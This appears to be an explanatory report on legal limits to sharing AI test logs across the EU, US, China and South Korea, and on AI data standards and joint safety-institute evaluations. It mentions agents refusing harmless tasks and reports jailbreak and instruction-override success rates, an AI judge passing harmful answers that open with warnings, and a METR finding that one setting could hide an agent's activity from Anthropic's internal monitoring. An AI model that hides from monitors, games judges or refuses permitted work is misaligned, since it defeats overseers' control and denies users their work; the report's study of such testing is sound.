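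The GDPR relaxes some of its other rules for scientific researchers. They can keep data for longer, reuse data collected for another purpose, and avoid notifying each person if that would take disproportionate effort. In return, they must use safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. These provisions make it easier to hold the logs, but researchers still need a legal basis to export them. The GDPR also requires member states to exempt journalism and academic expression from its transfer rules where that is necessary for free speech. This exemption may help a journalist who tests a chatbot more than the research provisions do, but it differs between countries.

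Who counts as a researcher is not always clear. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines research in its binding provisions. The Commission has proposed adding a definition to the GDPR, and Wyber expects it to influence other laws, including copyright. The wording could matter a great deal to freelance testers and companies' red teams, who do much the same work as academics but don't belong to a university.

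### Three arrangements with the United States

The EU has never found that American law as a whole protects personal data adequately. Instead, it has approved three successive arrangements for organisations that promise to follow certain principles.

The first arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to the US was Safe Harbour, which began in 2000. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's use of it after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck it down, finding that US national security demands took priority over the privacy principles and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge surveillance in court. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until 2020, when the court struck it down for similar reasons. The court left standard contractual clauses in place but made senders responsible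 for checking the law in the recipient's country.

The present arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on an American executive order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and gives Europeans a special review court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023, so it did not assess the Trump administration's removal, in January 2025, of three members of the board that monitors the surveillance safeguards. The removals left the board without a quorum.

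Testers can use the framework while it remains in force, but anyone planning a multi-year project should have a contract ready in case the framework ends. An American organisation can join only if the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation has authority over it, which excludes most universities and non-profits, where many independent testers work.

### American and Chinese security rules

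The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025. It restricts access to Americans' data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, by people who live mainly in those countries, and by companies with at least half their ownership there. Americans may not sell or license bulk data to these recipients, and may give them access through jobs, investments or service contracts only under strict security requirements. Data counts as bulk if it covers the genomes of more than 100 people, the biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 or the health data of more than 10,000.

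The rule targets commercial deals. In one of its examples, an American researcher exchanges bulk biological data with a colleague in one of the six countries while they write a paper together. The rule does not prohibit this, because neither pays the other. If an AI company hired a Beijing firm to test its medical chatbot and gave the firm 12,000 American users' conversations about their health, the security requirements would apply.

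China's rules depend on how much data is sent, how sensitive it is and who sends it. An ordinary organisation can export non-sensitive personal data about fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year without a special procedure. Exporting sensitive personal data, such as health records, requires either a certificate or a standard contract filed with the regulator. Once the sensitive data covers 10,000 people, a government security assessment is required. Exporting "important data", which could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked, also requires an assessment, even if the data isn't personal. Data from international academic cooperation is exempt from these procedures if it contains neither personal nor important data.

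A 2021 Chinese rule on software vulnerabilities may be a bigger obstacle for testers. It forbids giving details of an unpublished vulnerability to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. If it does, a tester in Beijing who finds one in a Chinese model could not legally send it to a colleague in Lisbon, even after removing all personal details.

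### When data stop being personal

The GDPR does not restrict exports of anonymous data, but data are anonymous only if nobody can reasonably identify the people in them. Replacing names with codes, known as pseudonymisation, does not by itself make data anonymous, because whoever holds the list that matches codes to names can reverse it.

The EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each writer's name, and kept the means of matching codes to names. Whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte could reasonably identify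 the writers. But the board could identify them, so it had to tell the writers when it collected their comments that Deloitte might receive them.

Under the ruling, the same file can be personal data for its sender but not for its recipient. The court did not make clear whether the transfer rules apply to such a file when the recipient is abroad. Because it judged the sender's duty to inform people from the sender's point of view, a cautious sender would assume that the transfer rules apply.

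Chatbot logs can also identify people through the prompts they contain. If the researcher in Lisbon replaces a woman's name and address with codes but leaves in the prompt that produced them, the colleague in Seoul can type the same prompt and may get her name and address back. The chatbot is then a reasonable means of identifying her. Removing the prompt would prevent this but would also remove the most important evidence of the flaw.

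The model may also be personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it. If a tester extracts personal data from a model, that is evidence that the model is not anonymous, so sending its weights abroad could be an export of personal data.

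In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that information would no longer have been personal data for an organisation without reasonable means of identifying the person. That resembles the court's reasoning, but regulators thought it went further. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject the change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports their complaint that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

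Member states sided with the regulators. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a draft of 21 May deleted the new test, even though the AI Act half of the package had reached provisional agreement two weeks earlier. The Council, which represents member states, settled its position in October. It kept the existing definition and added provisions on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. According to a Council explanatory note, the EDPB would have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. A later compromise (Council of the EU, 2026) added a paragraph on passing such data to others, the question *EDPS v SRB* left open for exporters.

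Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. For now, testers have to work with the old definition and the court's ruling.

The American rule applies to bulk data of the listed kinds even if they are anonymised or encrypted, because the government fears that a hostile state could identify people by combining datasets. Suppose an American hospital replaces 12,000 patients' names with codes and licenses the records to a testing company in Lisbon. If the company cannot reasonably identify anyone, the records may not be personal data for it under the GDPR. The hospital's contract must still forbid the company to resell or sublicense them to a buyer in Beijing.

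| Law | Are coded data still restricted? | Are anonymous data still restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Yes for whoever can match the codes to names; perhaps not for a recipient who cannot | No |
| US: bulk data rule | Yes, if they are a listed type and above the threshold | Yes, on the same conditions |
| China: export rules | Yes, they are still personal information | Only if they are "important data" |
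| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Yes, but scientists may use them without consent | No |

### Sending the Lisbon logs

The researcher needs a lawful reason to have the logs before considering sending them to Seoul. Under the GDPR, this could be a legitimate interest in research that outweighs the interests of the people in the logs. The medical detail needs a further justification, such as scientific research permitted by EU or national law. A researcher who gets this wrong could also lose Portugal's exemption from hacking law, which protects only testers who follow data protection law.

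The researcher should then remove whatever the colleague does not need. Someone checking whether the jailbreaks work in Korean needs the prompts, the settings and an account of what the chatbot revealed, but probably not a stranger's address. If some personal details have to stay, the researcher should check that the colleague's institution is subject to South Korea's data protection law, as the adequacy decision requires. The two should also agree in writing on how the colleague will use the logs and when to delete them. Otherwise, the colleague in Seoul could still have a copy after Portugal's ten-day deadline for deletion following a repair has passed for the researcher in Lisbon. The researcher should encrypt the file and keep a record of the transfer, but does not need a special permit or standard contractual clauses.

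If the colleague is in Boston, the researcher first checks whether the colleague's employer has joined the Data Privacy Framework. A university almost certainly has not, so the two sides would sign standard contractual clauses and the researcher would assess American surveillance law. The researcher can rely on the Commission's own assessment of that law, because the safeguards in the executive order cover all personal data sent from the EU to the United States, whichever legal basis the sender uses. The American bulk data rule does not affect a few strangers' details arriving from Portugal.

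Sending the logs to Beijing is much harder for the researcher in Lisbon. China has no EU adequacy decision, and Chinese law requires organisations to assist the country's intelligence services, so the researcher would struggle to show that a contract protects the people in the logs. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it. TikTok appealed. The sensible course is to send Beijing only material without personal data.

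China's export rules would have little effect on the colleague's reply. They exempt personal data that comes from abroad, is processed in China and is then sent back, as long as nobody has added Chinese personal data or "important data". A new jailbreak the colleague discovered could still fall under the rule on vulnerabilities.

### Removing or replacing the data

The simplest solution is to send the colleague only the prompts, which may contain no personal data even if the answers do, and have the colleague repeat the test. But hosted chatbots change, so failing to reproduce the original finding would not show that it was wrong. The colleague also could not check how the researcher had scored the original answers.

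Redaction keeps more of the evidence. The researcher can replace an address with a label such as "home address of a real person, confirmed in a public register", and use the same label each time that address appears. The colleague can then count how many people the chatbot exposed, but has to trust that the researcher checked the details were real. Someone else in the EU could check the originals and sign a statement confirming them, which would make the evidence much stronger.

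Hashing a phone number does not make it anonymous. A Portuguese phone number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret key before hashing prevents this, as long as the key stays in Lisbon.

Redaction takes a lot of time in larger tests. Charnock and colleagues note that lawyers and other staff may have to search a company's documents for personal data before evaluators can see them. Redaction also gives the company a chance to hide embarrassing findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

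*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. An auditor could then get an overview of millions of conversations without reading them. However, a summary may omit the one odd exchange that reveals a serious flaw, and if the company's own model writes the summary, the auditor is relying on the system under examination. The auditor should at least be able to choose a random sample of the original conversations and check the summary against it on the company's premises.

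Synthetic data are invented records that resemble real ones. They work well when the test does not depend on real people. The journalist who sent a chatbot invented CVs could share them all with a colleague in any country. Developers can also plant fake phone numbers in training data and check whether the finished model repeats them, which measures memorisation without exposing anyone.

A tester cannot use synthetic patient records to prove that a model has revealed a real patient's diagnosis, and the records may omit the unusual cases in which a medical chatbot fails. Some records generated from real ones may also resemble an actual patient closely enough to identify that person. A tester who uses synthetic records should explain how they were made and, where the law allows, compare at least some results with tests on real data.

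### Secure remote access

The holder of a file can let someone view it remotely instead of sending it. A framework by Hurel and colleagues, published by the British security think tank RUSI, sets out how AI companies could do this safely. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and covers only closed models, whose weights are not public.

The framework distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. At the middle level, they also get partial information about how the model works internally and may be able to retrain it. At the highest, they get everything, including the weights and training data. The framework then rates how much each kind of access increases risks such as model theft, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. Evaluation results are among the less dangerous to share overall, but they carry a high risk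 of accidental exposure because an attacker can use them to find a model's weaknesses.

Developers have reason to worry about leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The framework's remedies include no-export environments, which prevent evaluators from taking data out. It also recommends passwords that expire automatically and rules on how evaluators store, send and retain transcripts.

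These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but under the GDPR remote access from another country can still be a transfer, as it was in the TikTok case. The researcher would need the same legal basis to let the colleague in Beijing read the logs on a computer in Lisbon as to email them. Remote access would still help with the required legal assessment, because nobody in Beijing would have a copy for officials to seize. The colleague could also send analysis software to Lisbon and get back only totals, such as the number of successful jailbreaks. This may avoid exporting any personal data, but the colleague would miss anything they had not thought to count.

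Some of the framework's contract terms would also weaken the evidence. It recommends a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging, meaning the systematic collection of answers that someone could use to copy a model. The contract should explicitly exempt repeated jailbreak tests. The framework also recommends that contracts require data destruction, which could leave evaluators without proof if the company later disputed their findings. It would be better for an independent archive to keep a sealed copy for several years.

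Google supported the project, which is mainly concerned with protecting developers' secrets. The security advice may still be sound, but its benefit to people whose details appear in test logs is mostly incidental. The paper describes its risk ratings as only indicative and notes that no shared international standard for this kind of access exists. Until one does, an evaluator who works with several companies may have to satisfy different security rules for each.

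### Sending the tester to the data

The remaining option is for evaluators to travel to the data. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and get access similar to its own staff's. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can show evaluators more if they control what leaves the building. A company could provide the laptops, supervise the work and have lawyers review the evaluators' notes. Courts in patent cases already let experts inspect a rival's source code in this way, on secured computers and without taking copies.

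Testers on a visit can find things that would be hard to find in an exported file. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitoring system. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

Visitors can also ask for better data if theirs is inadequate. During an investigation at OpenAI that was planned for two days but took six, METR and Redwood Research questioned how staff had put together the datasets and asked for a fuller set of transcripts. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse, and the AI tools for this cost roughly $400,000, which few independent testers could afford.

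Travelling to the data can avoid some transfer rules. A Korean evaluator who joins a European team, works on its computers in Lisbon and takes nothing home has probably not caused an export. This is less certain if the evaluator is working for a Korean employer, because regulators could treat the employer as the recipient. The American bulk data rule generally treats anyone in the United States as an American, so a specialist from Beijing could look at more data there than at home. But a contract with the specialist's Chinese employer could fall under the rule. Taking a notebook of patients' details out of the country would also be an export.

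Embedded assessments also require an invitation from the company. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host them, but someone testing a chatbot from an ordinary account has no right to work inside either company. Even invited evaluators may leave most of the evidence at the company. Another expert who later doubts their conclusions cannot check the original records without being invited too.

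## Why do AI data standards differ between countries?

Two countries that can lawfully exchange test records may still disagree about whether the data behind a test was good enough. Data standards should help, because they specify how organisations choose, describe and check the data they use to train and test AI. International bodies, the EU, the United States and China all write such standards, but for different purposes and with different legal force.

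### Who writes the standards

The main international series of AI data standards is ISO/IEC 5259, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft each text and then vote on it. The parts listed in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025) include quality measures, management requirements and governance. Following the series is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

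Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 5259 have a lot of freedom. Part 2 is meant to help them achieve "their data quality objectives", according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5259-2* (2024), so each can choose its own. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics", according to Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/IEC 5259-3:2024* (2024). Two companies could both comply while checking their data in very different ways.

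In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request, which covers the governance and quality of datasets, among other subjects. These standards are optional too, but once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

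CEN and CENELEC have also adopted parts of the international series. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 5259-2:2025* (2025) records that Part 2 became a European standard in May 2025. Adoption alone does not create the legal presumption. The international series helps a company meet its own goals, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights, so a company could meet its goals and still fail to protect those people.

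American standards are mostly voluntary, and private bodies write many of them. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and has since prepared early drafts for standards bodies to develop, including one on documenting models and datasets. A voluntary framework can still have legal force. In Texas, for example, following the NIST framework can help a company avoid prosecution.

In China, the government directs standard-setting. Three national standards on generative AI took effect in November 2025, covering the security of services, training data and data labelling. They are formally "recommended", but ignoring them is risky because many companies must register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public, and the security assessment for registration draws on the standards' requirements.

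### Representative of whom?

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that ranks job applicants, trains it on American CVs, and wants to sell it in Portugal, the United States and China. The standard-setters for all three markets address whether those CVs are a suitable sample.

The AI Act classes most hiring tools as high-risk. Their training and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the tools are meant to assess. The data must also take account of the place and setting where employers will use the tools. The Act presumes that a company has met this last requirement if its data reflect that place, even without a harmonised standard. American CVs would probably not be enough for Portugal, where schools, job titles and names are different.

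ISO/IEC 5259 treats representativeness as a measurable quality, but the organisation chooses the population to compare its data with. If the company chose American applicants, its CVs could score well and still be a poor guide to how the chatbot would treat Portuguese applicants.

NIST's framework recommends that organisations document whether their data are representative and suitable, but it sets no minimum standard. An American employer could still face a discrimination claim if its hiring chatbot rejected too many applicants from one group, so the legal pressure comes more from hiring outcomes than from the dataset.

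China's rules for generative AI require companies to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. A 2024 technical document, which preceded the national standard on security, set specific limits. Companies were not to use a source if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful content, and they were to draw on several sources for each language. People also had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% acceptable. These limits are easy to verify, but they cover the data's content, including political content, rather than whom the data represent, so a collection of CVs could pass with hardly any women in it.

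| Standard or rule | What does it require on representativeness? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 | A way to measure it against a population the organisation chooses | No, unless a law or contract says so |
| EU AI Act and its planned standards | Data that suit the people and place the system is for | The Act is; the standards are optional but will give legal protection |
| NIST framework | Documentation, with no minimum level | No, though some state laws reward following it |
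| China's generative AI rules and standards | Diverse sources and limits on illegal content | The rules are; the standards are "recommended" but hard to ignore |

### Europe's missed deadlines

The company cannot yet look up how much Portuguese data would be "sufficient", because Europe's dataset standard is unfinished. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a new one in August 2025. The first standard, on how AI providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

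The task was large, and the drafters disagreed about how to do it. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group that works on AI standards, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could participate. A shortage of expertise caused some of the delay. Davenport, who led the working group, outlined a draft standard on bias in slides titled *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. He marked the part on measuring bias "help welcomed" and also asked for more input on dataset governance.

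In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let some draft standards skip the formal vote if national members and others respond positively when they comment on the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that when a draft skips the vote, those comments will be held for the next version of the standard. According to CMS, a law firm, the fast-tracked drafts include those on datasets and bias, and critics think that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps weaken the principle of consensus. The criticism is fair, since the bias standard may be published with an error that someone has already pointed out. But without any standard, companies would have to guess what the law requires.

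EU legislators responded by postponing the law itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI received the Council's final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It moved the rules for hiring tools and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. The postponement was reasonable because the drafters needed more time, but it does not resolve their disagreements. It also makes people who apply for jobs through hiring tools wait longer for protection.

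The delay matters less for the chatbot that the researcher in Lisbon tested, because the Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models and instead refers their developers to the code of practice. The European Parliament points out that the code does not give developers the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To find out whether the hiring chatbot treats ethnic minorities worse, the company needs to know or infer each applicant's ethnicity. European data protection law restricts the use of such information, but the 2024 text of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must not let anyone else see the sensitive data and must delete it once they have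 corrected the bias.

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the results for different sexes and ethnic groups. An audit with these categories could be hard to repeat in France, where the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not be based on people's ethnic or racial origin. The American categories would not suit Portugal well either, because "Hispanic" means little there and an audit that used them could miss discrimination against Roma or Cape Verdean applicants.

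A common standard could still specify how to calculate a difference between groups and report its uncertainty, but it could not determine which groups matter in every country or make it lawful to ask people whether they belong to one. Because the EU bans sharing the sensitive data, a foreign auditor also cannot check the individual records and may have to rely on totals.

### Who can afford to take part

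Even reading the standards costs money. ISO (2024) charges 159 Swiss francs for Part 3 of the 5259 series alone. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required free access to certain harmonised standards because such standards form part of EU law. The ruling does not provide free access to international standards that the EU has not harmonised.

Taking part costs far more, since experts have to attend meetings for years. Part 2 took from January 2021 to November 2024. Large companies can pay staff to do this, but few charities or universities can. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part in Europe's AI standards committee, according to the Council of the EU, but that figure shows little about how many represent the people AI systems affect. The EU funds a few groups to speak for consumers, workers and others, and the European Trade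 Union Confederation attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. However, only national standards bodies can vote.

Outsiders also struggle to find out who shaped a draft. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, grew out of a report and related questions to the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standard on quality management had already been published by then.

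Governments have their own reasons to keep control of standards. In 2022, the EU required its standards organisations to let national standards bodies make the decisions on standards requested by the Commission, partly because it was concerned about foreign companies' influence. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, is part of NIST and belongs to an international network of similar institutes. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will use the network to promote high-quality measurement but also to "advocate for U.S. interests". These aims can coincide, for example if a sound American method becomes the international one, but they conflict if a sound method would make an important American company's model look bad.

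### What happened when countries tested together

The network has run the most informative experiment so far on whether countries can test AI in the same way. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

In November 2024, what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a first exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to compare methods. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, lists benchmarks for the exercise that cover school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that small differences in method, or in how a tester had optimised the model, could affect the results.

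The second exercise, in February 2025, included a test of whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Another AI model judged each answer, and then people who spoke the language did too.

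On average, people found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results were usually a little worse in other languages than in English, and the models were weakest against jailbreaks. In its own tests, Japan's institute found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English, so testing only in English would have badly underestimated the risk.

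The AI judge was unreliable. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, human reviewers rated 111 as unacceptable, but the judge accepted 59 of these. It often approved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Japan's institute noted that the reviewers could see which model had produced each answer and the judge's verdict, which might have influenced them. If so, the judge could be even less reliable than these figures suggest.

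Differences in translation, law and judgement also affected the results:

- The English prompt asked how to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used a word that means "copy", which is a much more innocent request.
- One prompt treated a request for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was lawful there. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035.
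- English and French reviewers read similar answers about disabling copyright protection. The French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, and the English reviewer did not.

Better coordination could fix the first problem and reduce the third. But in the copyright problem, both countries are right under their own law, so the best solution would be to label the prompt with the countries where it applies. However, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to the reviewers.

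The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led tests on cyberattacks. In the fraud and leak tests, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking services. One passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%.

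An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool, so these low scores do not measure dangerous behaviour alone. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The translators caused some failures too, for instance by translating a name in the task but not in the software the agent had to use. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way, so the exercise could not reliably rank languages whose scores were close.

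Some institutes changed the test to see what difference it made. South Korea's institute ran one model five times at each temperature setting and found that temperature had no significant effect. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones. France's institute tried a different model and rewrote the AI judge's instructions. Such experiments show which details every laboratory must match. On this evidence, translation and scoring deserve more attention than temperature, though the temperature result comes from only one model.

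### Who ran the tests

The institutes did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

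Kenya contributed more with each round of testing. It first reviewed answers in Kiswahili, then wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the countries best able to spot their errors had little control over the scoring. India, where people speak Telugu and Hindi, had no institute in the network.

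Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada's case shows that money is not the only explanation. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of an exercise. This would be slower and more expensive than having Singapore run everything, but it would show whether Kenya could get the same result on its own, which matters if other countries are to rely on Kenyan tests.

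Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. The network met in San Diego in December 2025, took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) has since announced a document on best practice. Agreed practices would make later tests easier to compare, but they do not oblige any government to accept another's results.

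### From comparison to recognition

Several official documents compare one country's framework with another's. NIST has published comparisons of its framework with Singapore's AI Verify and with Japan's guidelines for businesses. In Europe, a technical report listed in Genorma's *CEN/CLC/TR 18115:2024* (2024) describes the links between many international standards and regulations on AI data. If the hiring company has already documented its CVs for NIST's framework, the comparison with AI Verify can show which parts of that documentation it could reuse in Singapore, but not whether a regulator there would be satisfied.

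Countries would need mutual recognition agreements to accept each other's AI tests, and none appears to be in force. The AI Act would allow testing bodies in another country to assess high-risk systems for the European market if that country reaches an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. Singapore, Finland and Germany already recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for some smart devices. Recognition would be easier for security tests than for bias tests, because a camera's resistance to hacking should not change between countries, while a hiring chatbot that is fair to Finns may not be fair to Singaporeans.

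On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Unlike the testing network, the G20 includes China and India. The compact is still a proposal, and it would need common methods before countries could rely much on each other's independent checks.

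### One standard or several?

The case for a single standard is strongest where countries repeat the same work. For the third joint exercise, the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools. If every country built its own versions, most would test fewer languages or not test at all. Duplicate requirements also favour large companies, which can afford a compliance team for each market.

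A single standard can spread a mistake everywhere. If all ten institutes had relied on the same AI judge and nobody had checked its Japanese verdicts, they would have agreed on the wrong results. A standard that takes nearly four years to write may also be out of date when it is published. Work on Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259, for example, began almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. Writing faster has drawbacks too, as shown by Europe's decision to leave comments for the next version.

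A standard that every country must accept may also be weak. Drafters can agree more easily that a company should manage data quality than on how much bad data is too much, so Part 3 of the international series leaves out detailed metrics. China's 5% limit is precise, but other countries would not accept its definition of illegal content. A weak common standard does little harm unless a treaty or trade agreement stops governments from requiring anything stricter.

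It would make sense to standardise how testers describe their data and calculate results, but let each country decide which populations to test and what result is good enough. For example, a company that uses a chatbot to assess CVs in the United States and Portugal could keep one file that records where its test CVs came from, whom they represent, and how the chatbot treated each group the company could lawfully compare. American and Portuguese authorities could both read the file and apply their own limits. The company would still need to test the chatbot on Portuguese CVs, because the American test cannot show how it treats Portuguese applicants.

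The same approach could work for safety tests, with some prompts shared by every country and others written locally, like Kenya's fraud tasks. Governments would also need evidence that another country's laboratory gets the same results as their own. The institutes could have several laboratories run identical tasks on the same model and publish how much the results differ. In the second exercise's language tests, only Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's work, each in one language.
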